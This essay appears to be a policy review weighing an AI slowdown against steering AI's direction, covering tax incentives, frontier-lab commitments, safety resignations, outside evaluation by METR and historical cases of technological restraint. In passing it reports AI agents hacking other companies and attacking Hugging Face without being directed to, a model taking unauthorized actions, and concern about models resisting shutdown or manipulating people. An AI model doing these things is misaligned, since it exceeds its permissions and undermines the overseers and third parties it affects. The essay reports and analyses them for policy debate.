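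Japan's case supports the theory, but the delay lasted two hundred years, far longer than any supporter of an AI slowdown has asked for. Competition limited how long Japan could hold back, but the sea gave it more time. A country slowing AI alone would have much less. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows eightfold a year, a country one year behind has models that can complete tasks only an eighth as long.

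The pressure of competition also varies. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system affects how strongly they compete. They study how countries adopt technology, much of it invented abroad, so their argument bears only indirectly on how fast companies invent. But if they are right, the competition that supposedly makes the pace impossible to choose depends partly on how states treat each other. Other critics of Mechanize add that humanity's ability to coordinate can improve. This is possible, but it would have to happen within the next few years to affect frontier AI.

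Competition selects against restraint only if some competitor does not hold back. If every state able to build frontier AI accepted the same limit, none would lose its position to another by obeying it. Dafoe himself told 80,000 Hours that with global coordination, humanity could deploy AI only as far as was safe, even if researchers had not fully solved how to make it behave as intended. His theory is therefore a serious argument against slowing down alone for long, but it mainly explains why a collective slowdown needs agreement. A determinist who still thinks the pace cannot be chosen has to predict that the few states able to build frontier AI will fail to agree, or will cheat if they do.

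## The case for steering AI instead of slowing it

People who accept that laws affect the pace of AI can still argue that society should change which kinds of AI are profitable rather than slow development down. On this view, the trouble comes from what markets reward. If companies earn the most by replacing workers, flattering users and leaving other people to bear the damage, they will do the same things more slowly under a slowdown, which would also postpone the good uses of AI.

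### Who decides what technology is for

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine two AI tools that an airline might buy for its maintenance crews. The first guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through every step until robots can take over, so certified mechanics' training loses its value. The second analyzes photographs and diagnostic data, suggests tests and does the paperwork, but only a trained mechanic can use it. Both tools keep planes flying, but the economists call the second pro-worker because it makes human expertise more valuable.

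They think firms buy too few tools of the second kind, partly because workers with essential knowledge can bargain for higher pay, which gives managers a reason to make those workers replaceable. Suppose a firm divides $100 million between workers, who get $60 million, and owners, who get $40 million. A new system would lower the total to $95 million but let the owners cut the workers' share to $45 million. The owners would then get $50 million, so they install the system even though the firm will produce less.

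Acemoglu and Johnson make the historical version of this argument in *Power and Progress* (2023). They say the direction of technology depends on who has power and what they believe, and that most people share in the gains only when institutions make firms share them. In a passage that Dawn quotes, they write that prosperity became widespread only where societies moved away from "arrangements that primarily served a narrow elite".

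By the end of the nineteenth century, a few companies such as Standard Oil dominated American industry. In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) recounts how reformers then won antitrust laws, a federal income tax and more room for collective bargaining, so that workers shared in the growth of industries such as carmaking. In recent decades, deregulation and weaker unions shifted bargaining power back to firms. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that the uneven effects of automation account for 50–70% of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980, and Acemoglu fears that AI will continue the trend.

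The economics blogger Noah Smith is not persuaded by the history. Noahpinion's *Book review* points out that wages rose fast in China and Bangladesh, which used modern versions of the textile machines blamed for poverty in industrial Britain. This is a good objection to blaming the machines, but a weaker one to the claim that results depend on the society using them, because that claim would also explain why similar machines had different effects.

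### A tax code that favors machines

Inventors tend to work on what pays, so prices, taxes and subsidies affect both which technologies firms use today and which ones exist in ten years. Economists call this directed technical change. The US tax code is one source of such incentives. Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), which summarizes a draft paper, puts the effective tax rate above 28.5% for labor and at about 5% for equipment and software.

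Suppose a worker would do a job for $80 after tax, and the owner of an equally capable machine would want $90 after tax. Before taxes are added, the worker is cheaper. But if each tax is a share of what the firm pays, the worker costs the firm about $112 and the machine about $95, so the firm chooses the machine. As sales of such machines grow, their makers spend more on improving them. After a few years the machine may be cheaper even without the tax advantage, and by then repealing it would not bring the job back.

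In Acemoglu's lecture, the technology that wins is the one that maximizes

Y − B × Γ(α)

where α measures how much production relies on capital rather than labor, Y is output, and Γ(α) is the cost of developing that kind of technology. B equals a constant times (1 − κ) × (1 − η). A subsidy for machines raises κ, and a preference for machines among researchers raises η. If κ is 0.2 and η is 0.25, B falls to 60% of its undistorted value, so developing machine-heavy technology looks 40% cheaper than it is.

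The tax advantage seems to explain only a small part of what has happened to workers. In the published paper, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that moving from the US taxes of the 2010s to the best ones would raise employment by 4.02% and labor's share of income by 0.78 percentage points, about a ninth of the seven points that share lost between 1980 and 2017. Congress has since moved the other way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), the 2025 tax act again lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. Through tax rules like this one, government is already steering AI development, though perhaps not on purpose.

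### The goal of matching people

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), a Harvard discussion paper, mainly criticizes researchers' preferences, the η in that formula. It blames a vision of AI in which machines compete with people, work without them, and leave decisions to a small group of engineers. It denies that capitalism alone is to blame. Social media companies, for instance, trained their systems to maximize clicks, which poorly predict whether customers are satisfied or will come back. A company that cared only about profit should have picked a better measure.

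The paper's economic argument is that machines roughly as good as people can replace workers while adding little to output. Machines that are much worse than people at a task replace nobody, and much better ones bring large gains, so human parity is the least useful target for researchers. The paper argues for projects like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, a task computers already did better than people. AlphaFold helps medical researchers do their own work.

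This is a good reason not to stop at human parity, but AI companies don't plan to stop there. If models pass quickly from slightly worse than people to much better, the period when they replace workers for little gain will be short, though those workers will still have lost their jobs. A general slowdown at the wrong moment could prolong that period.

### Schneier's two kinds of problem

The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues for steering AI instead of slowing it. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published on Schneier on Security in August 2026, he divides complaints about AI into two groups. The first concerns technological problems, such as models mixing up facts or falling for stupid tricks, and developers have made progress on these. The second concerns incentives in a capitalist system, including who gets the benefits, who pays for the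 energy, and whether publishers lose their content and revenue. Schneier quotes the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's remark that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism".

His example is an AI assistant for a doctor. It could give the doctor more time to listen to patients and explain things. Or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The technology is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens.

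Some faults belong in both groups. Schneier counts flattery and false confidence as technological problems, but he says developers choose to train models that please users this way. He accepts that capitalism and technology influence each other, but separates them to show that society can make a choice about each.

He points to Apertus as an alternative to both private profit and authoritarian control. Swiss universities, research funders and supercomputing centers built this AI model. They trained it on data licensed for the purpose, using hydropower and computers the public already owned. Its developers have no investors to repay, which gives them a reason to produce a public good.

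Schneier concludes that pauses in AI research, moratoria on data centers and federal screening of frontier models are misdirected because they treat social problems as technical ones. He would make companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, tax and redistribute their profits, enforce antitrust law strongly, and give corporations duties to people other than their majority shareholders.

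Schneier is right about the doctors, because a year's pause in training would do nothing for the four who lose their jobs to an assistant that already exists. But a town that wants a moratorium because data centers raise its electricity bills is objecting to who pays, which is a capitalism problem by his own definition. And people who want a pause because they fear losing control of AI are worried about a technological problem. To show that they are focused on the wrong problem, Schneier would need to argue that this danger is small or that a pause would not reduce it. He does argue that China's success with openly released models makes secrecy and pledges to hold back futile, but that argument concerns whether restraint would work, not the size of the danger.

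### When labor loses its value

Steering AI toward helping workers makes sense only while their work has economic value. In the model Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) present in *Steering Technological Progress*, steering helps more when the safety net is less efficient. A government that could compensate people cheaply would do better to accept the most productive technology and share the proceeds.

As technology lowers the value of labor, steering at first becomes more useful. Past a certain point it becomes less useful, and the best policy relies more on redistribution. A measure that raises wages by 10% gives $6,000 to someone who earns $60,000, but only $600 to someone whose pay has fallen to $6,000. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that steering should then aim increasingly at human well-being rather than at making labor productive.

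The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, a plain account of this research, says that favoring worker-friendly AI now would "buy time" to build other institutions, such as a universal income that grows with capital income. Supporters of a slowdown make much the same case. Both policies are partly meant to give governments time to prepare, and the choice between them depends on which provides more time relative to what society gives up.

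### Can anyone pick the direction?

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for institutions to steer AI toward complementing people (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The statement named no policies. Noah Smith refused to sign, arguing that inventors can't know how businesses will use their inventions, just as James Watt in 1765 could not have foreseen most uses of steam power (*We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but radiologist hiring boomed. Smith had earlier complained that *Power and Progress* contains no example of a government or union pushing a company toward a different technology for the sake of workers.

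The economist Joshua Gans thinks even the goal of steering is unclear. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an expert's abilities may lower the expert's pay. Universal schooling did the same to the few who could already read, yet people don't call it anti-worker. Gans wants advocates of steering to identify what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service.

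These objections are strong against a panel of officials that approves or rejects inventions by how many jobs it expects them to create, but weaker against correcting a known distortion, such as a tax system that treats a worker and a machine unequally. Officials can see that unequal treatment without predicting the future of robotics, although finding the ideal tax rates takes some guesswork. Smith himself would instead subsidize wages with taxes on income from capital. He notes that this would also encourage inventions that help workers, if inventors can foresee their effects at all. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether officials should choose technologies or only change the prices that inventors face.

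Governments can't avoid steering AI when they are the customer. Public insurance pays for 43% of US health spending, so its reimbursement rules will affect the kinds of medical AI that companies build. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records from about 10% of American hospitals to nearly all in under a decade. The law shows that a government can spread a technology it has chosen, though it may choose poorly.

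### Steering that slows and steering that doesn't

Some steering does not delay other AI projects. For example, a Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that speaks for couriers with hearing impairments and transcribes customers' replies. The gap in customer reviews between those couriers and others closed.

A large effort to steer AI in one direction takes skilled researchers and chips away from others, because both are scarce in the short run. Screening new products also takes time, and Smith warns that it would delay American companies but not their Chinese rivals. Schneier's reforms would probably slow AI as well, though he may not want that. He writes that companies keep retraining models at the largest possible scale because of market incentives, not because the technology requires it. If he is right, changing those incentives enough would lead to fewer and smaller training runs.

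Differential technological development, a term associated with Bostrom, means choosing which technologies to speed up and which to slow so that protective ones arrive before dangerous ones. Suppose that AI able to break into most hospital networks will exist in two years, and that tools to repair those networks will take three. Hospitals would be exposed for a year. Developing the tools a year sooner would close the gap, and so would delaying the AI by a year. Speeding up the tools is better if extra funding can achieve it, because it requires giving up only money. But if no amount of funding could bring the tools forward by more than six months, someone would also have to delay the AI by six months to close the gap.

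The same technology can often both protect people and endanger them. A model that finds flaws in software helps either hospitals or criminals, depending on who gets it first. Protection then depends on giving defenders early access, which means delaying the release to everyone else.

### Public ownership and rival states

Apertus shows that a public body can build AI without investors. It does not stop private companies from racing, and Schneier doesn't claim that it matches their best models. A government could go further and take over the frontier companies, but other governments would still be competing. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, which doesn't include profit, two bitterly opposed governments would run the same risk of disaster as two equally opposed companies.

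Governments have also helped start such races. Siddarth and colleagues write that fear of foreigners getting ahead has been a constant theme among advocates of AI investment since the American response to Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project in 1982.

Public ownership could still relieve some of the competitive pressure. Amodei estimates that American developers can be further ahead of Chinese developers than of each other. A single public developer would have no domestic rival, so it could use part of that longer lead to work on safety. But public ownership would also put the most powerful AI under one authority, the outcome defenders of competition fear most.

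### When the danger is general capability

Acemoglu and colleagues describe pro-worker AI as a different way of using technology rather than a different technology. Writing in February 2026, they also assume that AI able to outdo people at most work is distant, and that AI is too unreliable to act alone in most expert jobs. At the rate METR estimated, the length of the tasks AI can complete alone grew more than fivefold by December, so an argument that depends on AI needing a human partner has to be rechecked every few months.

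Better uses and better owners give limited protection if a model's capabilities make it dangerous. OpenAI's agents hacked other companies even though nobody had directed them to a harmful use, and a public laboratory that trained agents the same way could have had the same accident.

Steering can still help if it changes how models behave, not just what people use them for. The four rules in Microsoft's draft code, such as the one against resisting shutdown, aim to do this. To enforce them by law, a regulator would need tests that show whether a model obeys, and would have to decide what happens when a model fails or when no reliable test exists yet. If the regulator bars the developer from training a more capable model until the problem is solved, the steering rule becomes a conditional pause.

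## How AI companies act when safety and revenue conflict

People who distrust AI companies predict that the companies will sacrifice safety whenever it costs them money. The companies have now made enough decisions for outsiders to test that prediction.

Self-interest can explain almost anything an AI company says about how fast it should move. Racing wins customers, while calling for everybody to slow down may win recruits and goodwill in Washington and could preserve the caller's lead. Suppose that 90% of sincerely cautious companies would call for a slowdown, and that 80% of companies only posing as cautious would too. If the two kinds are equally common, a company that makes the call is only 53% likely to be sincere. Now suppose that 60% of the cautious companies would delay a valuable training run for safety's sake, but only 10% of the others would. A company that does so is 86% likely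 to be sincere, provided outsiders can confirm the delay. Sacrifices that outsiders can check are therefore much better evidence than statements. By that standard, the companies have given people more reason to doubt that they will keep their promises than to doubt that they are sincere.

### OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders said it would work for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its April 2018 Charter, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful rival that came close to building human-level AI first. By 2019 it wanted more computing power than donors would pay for, so it set up a company under the nonprofit's control to take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in.

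In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board had not accused him of any particular safety failure, but its legal control gave it little power against staff and investors who wanted the company to carry on.

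In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It completed the rest on 28 October 2025, becoming a public benefit corporation like Anthropic and removing the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares at that point, and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation still appoints the directors and can remove them.

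OpenAI capped investors' returns as a safeguard against the profit motive, then removed the cap when it needed more capital. Its nonprofit seems to have kept control largely because public officials pressed for it. Delaware's attorney general also required directors to disregard shareholders' returns when deciding safety and security questions.

### Promises that changed

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all loosened published commitments in 2025 or 2026, and all three gave competition as part of the reason.

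On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles and dropped a list of uses it had promised to avoid, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and a colleague cited global competition for leadership in AI. On 15 April OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that matches dangerous capabilities to safeguards. OpenAI may now relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. It said it would first confirm that the danger had actually changed, would announce the decision, and would stay more careful than the rival. Even so, OpenAI's safeguards now depend partly on what the least careful developer does.

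Anthropic had promised the most. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to that model. The standard no longer covered theft by some employees with access to systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) lists this as part of a gap between the company's warnings and its conduct. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors pressed ahead.

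Kaplan may be right. If careless rivals would take the lead, Anthropic's promise to stop on its own was a mistake. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, and it seems to have been persuaded only as the promise became expensive to keep.

Companies also strengthened some of their safety policies. In September 2025, Google extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover models that manipulate people or resist shutdown. Anthropic's 2026 policy introduced regular public reports on the risks of its models, which gave outsiders something specific to criticize.

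Anthropic's behavior in June 2026 is harder to interpret. According to a timeline by The Next Web, the company filed confidentially to sell shares on 1 June, called for a coordinated slowdown later that week, and on 9 June released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark. The company may have sincerely believed that only a joint slowdown would help, or it may have wanted a reputation for caution without giving anything up.

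### Two resignations

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon accused OpenAI's staff of failing to absorb the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff understood them well but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

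Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still had equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show that he was right. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what competitive pressure would do later. The journalist Ian Krietzberg told Fortune (2026) that Coxon had revealed no private information and alleged no "specific company wrongdoing".

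Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment science team, agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, a colleague who also stayed, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. It is difficult to see what Anthropic gains from Hubinger saying it has no plan, although talk of AI's terrible power can also serve as advertising.

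*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) noted that neither company replied at first. Anthropic then told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had loosened in February. City AM also mentions a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release.

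David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for a dozen OpenAI launches (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)), called the company's culture "broken" in The Atlantic on 3 October. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models get more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He wanted the kind of rigor that nuclear power plants require.

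An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (Newsradio 600 KOGO, 2026) reports that the company had also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its safety standards. Since releases bring in money, the delay is evidence against the charge that OpenAI always puts revenue ahead of safety. It doesn't fully answer Robinson, because a company can stop every time it finds a problem and still find some problems too late. OpenAI's earlier pause that summer was also short. Nolan reports that on 28 August the company began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

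Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable departures or mass statements over safety at frontier companies since 2023. These form a pattern, but the companies employ tens of thousands of people, and resignations are a biased sample because satisfied employees seldom publish essays saying so.

### An outside review and a study of four companies

In its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR had access to evidence that journalists and most critics did not. Its best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"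 and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This shows that a company can reach the right answer on evidence too weak to support it. It doesn't show bad faith, and a company acting in bad faith would probably not have shown METR those examples. The risk is low mainly because models are limited, so it will rise as they improve, which makes the result less reassuring than it looks.

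*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines what happens to ethics teams at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft when competition intensifies. Frimpong coded public documents and news reports by whether ethics staff had formal structures, real authority, and a way to escalate concerns. All four companies had principles and review processes. In his reading, those processes were mostly advisory, had less time as release cycles shortened, and rarely had the authority to change a major decision. He calls this "ethics suppression" to distinguish it from ethics washing, in which a company adopts principles mainly for show. Ethics staff at these companies may be sincere but have no power to delay a product.

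The idea is useful, but the study is weak evidence that competition is the cause. Frimpong chose companies that already had documented controversies, so he was likely to find trouble. He had no comparison group of companies under less pressure. He treats Microsoft as further support, even though conflict there was less visible. His main example at Google, the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, dates from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT started the current race. He acknowledges that he worked alone, interviewed nobody and saw no internal records, and he did not study Anthropic. Despite these problems, he is right to suggest that anyone judging a company's ethics process should find out whether its reviewers can stop a release.

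### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by AI company employees on 28 July, says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It says society "may need the option to buy time".

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that the AI employees who signed the open letter asked the US government only to support work on tools for pacing AI, not to slow anyone down yet. The letter did not commit their employers to anything or mention extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause extinction, thought the letter far too soft. In remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he compared the signers to engineers who fear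 that a bridge may collapse but open their statement by praising the commutes it could provide.

The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously. The signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses rough staff numbers from LinkedIn.

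The signatories did not all agree. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

Many of the employees who signed the letter had their employers' support. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Signing was probably harder at Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs that same day for their talk of "doom." Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, criticized the chief executives who signed: "It is their company. They could just stop." According to the letter, each company faces too much competitive pressure to stop alone. That pressure may excuse a company for continuing to train models,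 but not for neglecting precautions that would cost it little.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei went further than the letter on 12 September by calling for the slowdown itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for it, the start of recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which he thought every developer should treat as its own failure. He proposed three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, common safety standards and speed limits for companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed only to the evaluators, while the steps most likely to cost it revenue depended on agreement from other companies and governments.

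In his November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which he thinks one company can improve the others without a law. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

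In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one toward safety practices he considers inadequate and one toward superintelligence. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz's judgement seems fair: when doing the right thing requires a sacrifice, Anthropic sometimes does it and sometimes doesn't.

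### Evaluators with desks and a delayed training run

Anthropic's conduct that autumn is better evidence than either essay. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR employees now had access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. The groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

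METR had also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff about the speed of its work. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the acceleration came from AI's help, Ortutay reports. A company about to sell shares might welcome that estimate, though one that wanted to look slow would not.

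Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, Fortune reports. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that in November the company moved more than 100 additional technical staff away from teams that advance capabilities.

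Delaying pretraining from November to January probably cost Anthropic more. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. What the decision reveals about Anthropic is a separate question from how much safety work can be done in six weeks.

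Outsiders can learn less from this episode because they can't see Anthropic's schedule. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company might have just finished pretraining a batch of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. The embedded METR staff may be able to determine who is right, if their access covers the training plans and they publish what they find.

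In February Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone. To its credit, it held back alone nine months later without being obliged to. But it chose the length of the delay and will itself judge whether the work is good enough to resume, so the public is relying on the same discretion Anthropic used to drop the promise.

### Karpf's objection

Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei means what he writes. But he argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Anthropic already does much of the testing it wants the law to require, so a mandate would burden its rivals more. Slowing the whole frontier could also keep the leading company ahead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf adds that Amodei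 was not worried enough to postpone selling shares.

Karpf expects the evaluators to fail for a more practical reason. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's engineers, with the same skills and a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators earn similar salaries, somebody deeply invested in Anthropic will probably be paying them. Supervisors inside banks have real power because the government puts them there. Unless the government does the same for AI evaluators, he thinks, the arrangement will resemble the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts until Enron collapsed.

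Amodei's November essay, written after Karpf's critique, contains the best reply to the charge of self-dealing. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, he adds that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company writing rules for its own convenience would more likely ask for a single national standard and immunity from liability. A rule can also be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it. Hygiene inspections, for example, benefit both restaurants with clean kitchens and their customers.

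METR published its critical review five days after Anthropic announced the new access, and that is evidence against capture. METR also said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which weakens the comparison with Arthur Andersen but makes the salary gap harder to close. However, one severe review is little evidence of how evaluators will behave after sharing an office for several years with the people they assess.

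Banking has partial remedies that AI companies could not credibly adopt on their own. The main federal regulator of national banks charges them fees but employs the examiners itself, and senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Applying such rules to AI would require a statute, which Karpf and Amodei both want in some form. Without one, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

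## Whether societies have restrained profitable technologies before

A law that slowed AI would have to hold against companies with a great deal of money to lose. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that restraint is ordinary, in reply to the many people who feared AI but once assumed that no such restraint could work. It says the world "barely pursues any technologies" and has slowed several valuable ones, including fracking, genetically modified food and much of medical research, out of concern for safety or ethics.

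Grace also argued that slowing one technology does not mean opposing technology in general, any more than refusing radioactive toothpaste does. A large reward also does not guarantee that anyone will pursue it quickly. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold held back bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. The delay came from neglect rather than restraint, so it is not a precedent for a slowdown, but it does suggest that economic pressure is weaker than Mechanize's founders suppose.

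AI Impacts, a research group that Grace cofounded, has looked for closer precedents. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, studied nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the planet, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet opposition from scientists and activists has stopped even small experiments.

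It is much less clear who would have profited. Vaccine trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have saved many thousands of lives during the covid pandemic, but it is not obvious that Pfizer would have earned more by selling its vaccine a month or two sooner. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this uncertainty about profit the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

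Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, covers many more cases in less detail. It lists nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that spread radioactive dust, an early Soviet internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states began or considered. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The full survey has about 160 candidate cases, though Maas says many need much more analysis. The five cases below are better documented.

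### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the US government to paying most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner. Boeing won the contract, and airlines reserved more than 100 of the planes. Opponents objected to the subsidy, the noise and, later, the possible damage to the ozone layer. When the government tested sonic booms over Oklahoma City for six months in 1964, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end the funding. By then the government had spent about $1 billion, and thousands of Boeing workers lost their jobs.

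Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner but did not ban it. No private investor took over, so this is weak evidence about restraining profitable technologies. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service, and the two governments never recovered what they had spent on development. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration went further and banned civil supersonic flight over land, which closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles to supersonic airliners. The ban had been in place for more than half a century when President Trump ordered the agency in June 2025 to repeal it.

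### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA that researchers and, soon, drug companies wanted to use. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumor viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules that were stricter for experiments thought to be more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then began to relax them in 1979 because the feared harms had not appeared.

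The voluntary pause lasted about seven months and caused little disruption, but the rules that followed caused more. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make insulin with human DNA had to take its work to a British military laboratory with strict enough containment. Its rivals at the new company Genentech used synthetic DNA, which the rules restricted less, and succeeded first.

Asilomar is the precedent AI researchers mention most fondly, but the biologists paused before there was much money to lose, as Genentech was only founded later, in 1976. AI Impacts similarly argues that the taboo on geoengineering worked when the field had hardly begun, whereas thousands of people have already invested their careers in AI.

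### Cloned and gene-edited babies

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, a few fertility doctors said they would clone people. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, and others cut off public money for it. Nearly 30 years later nobody has shown that a cloned human exists, though a company founded by a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced one.

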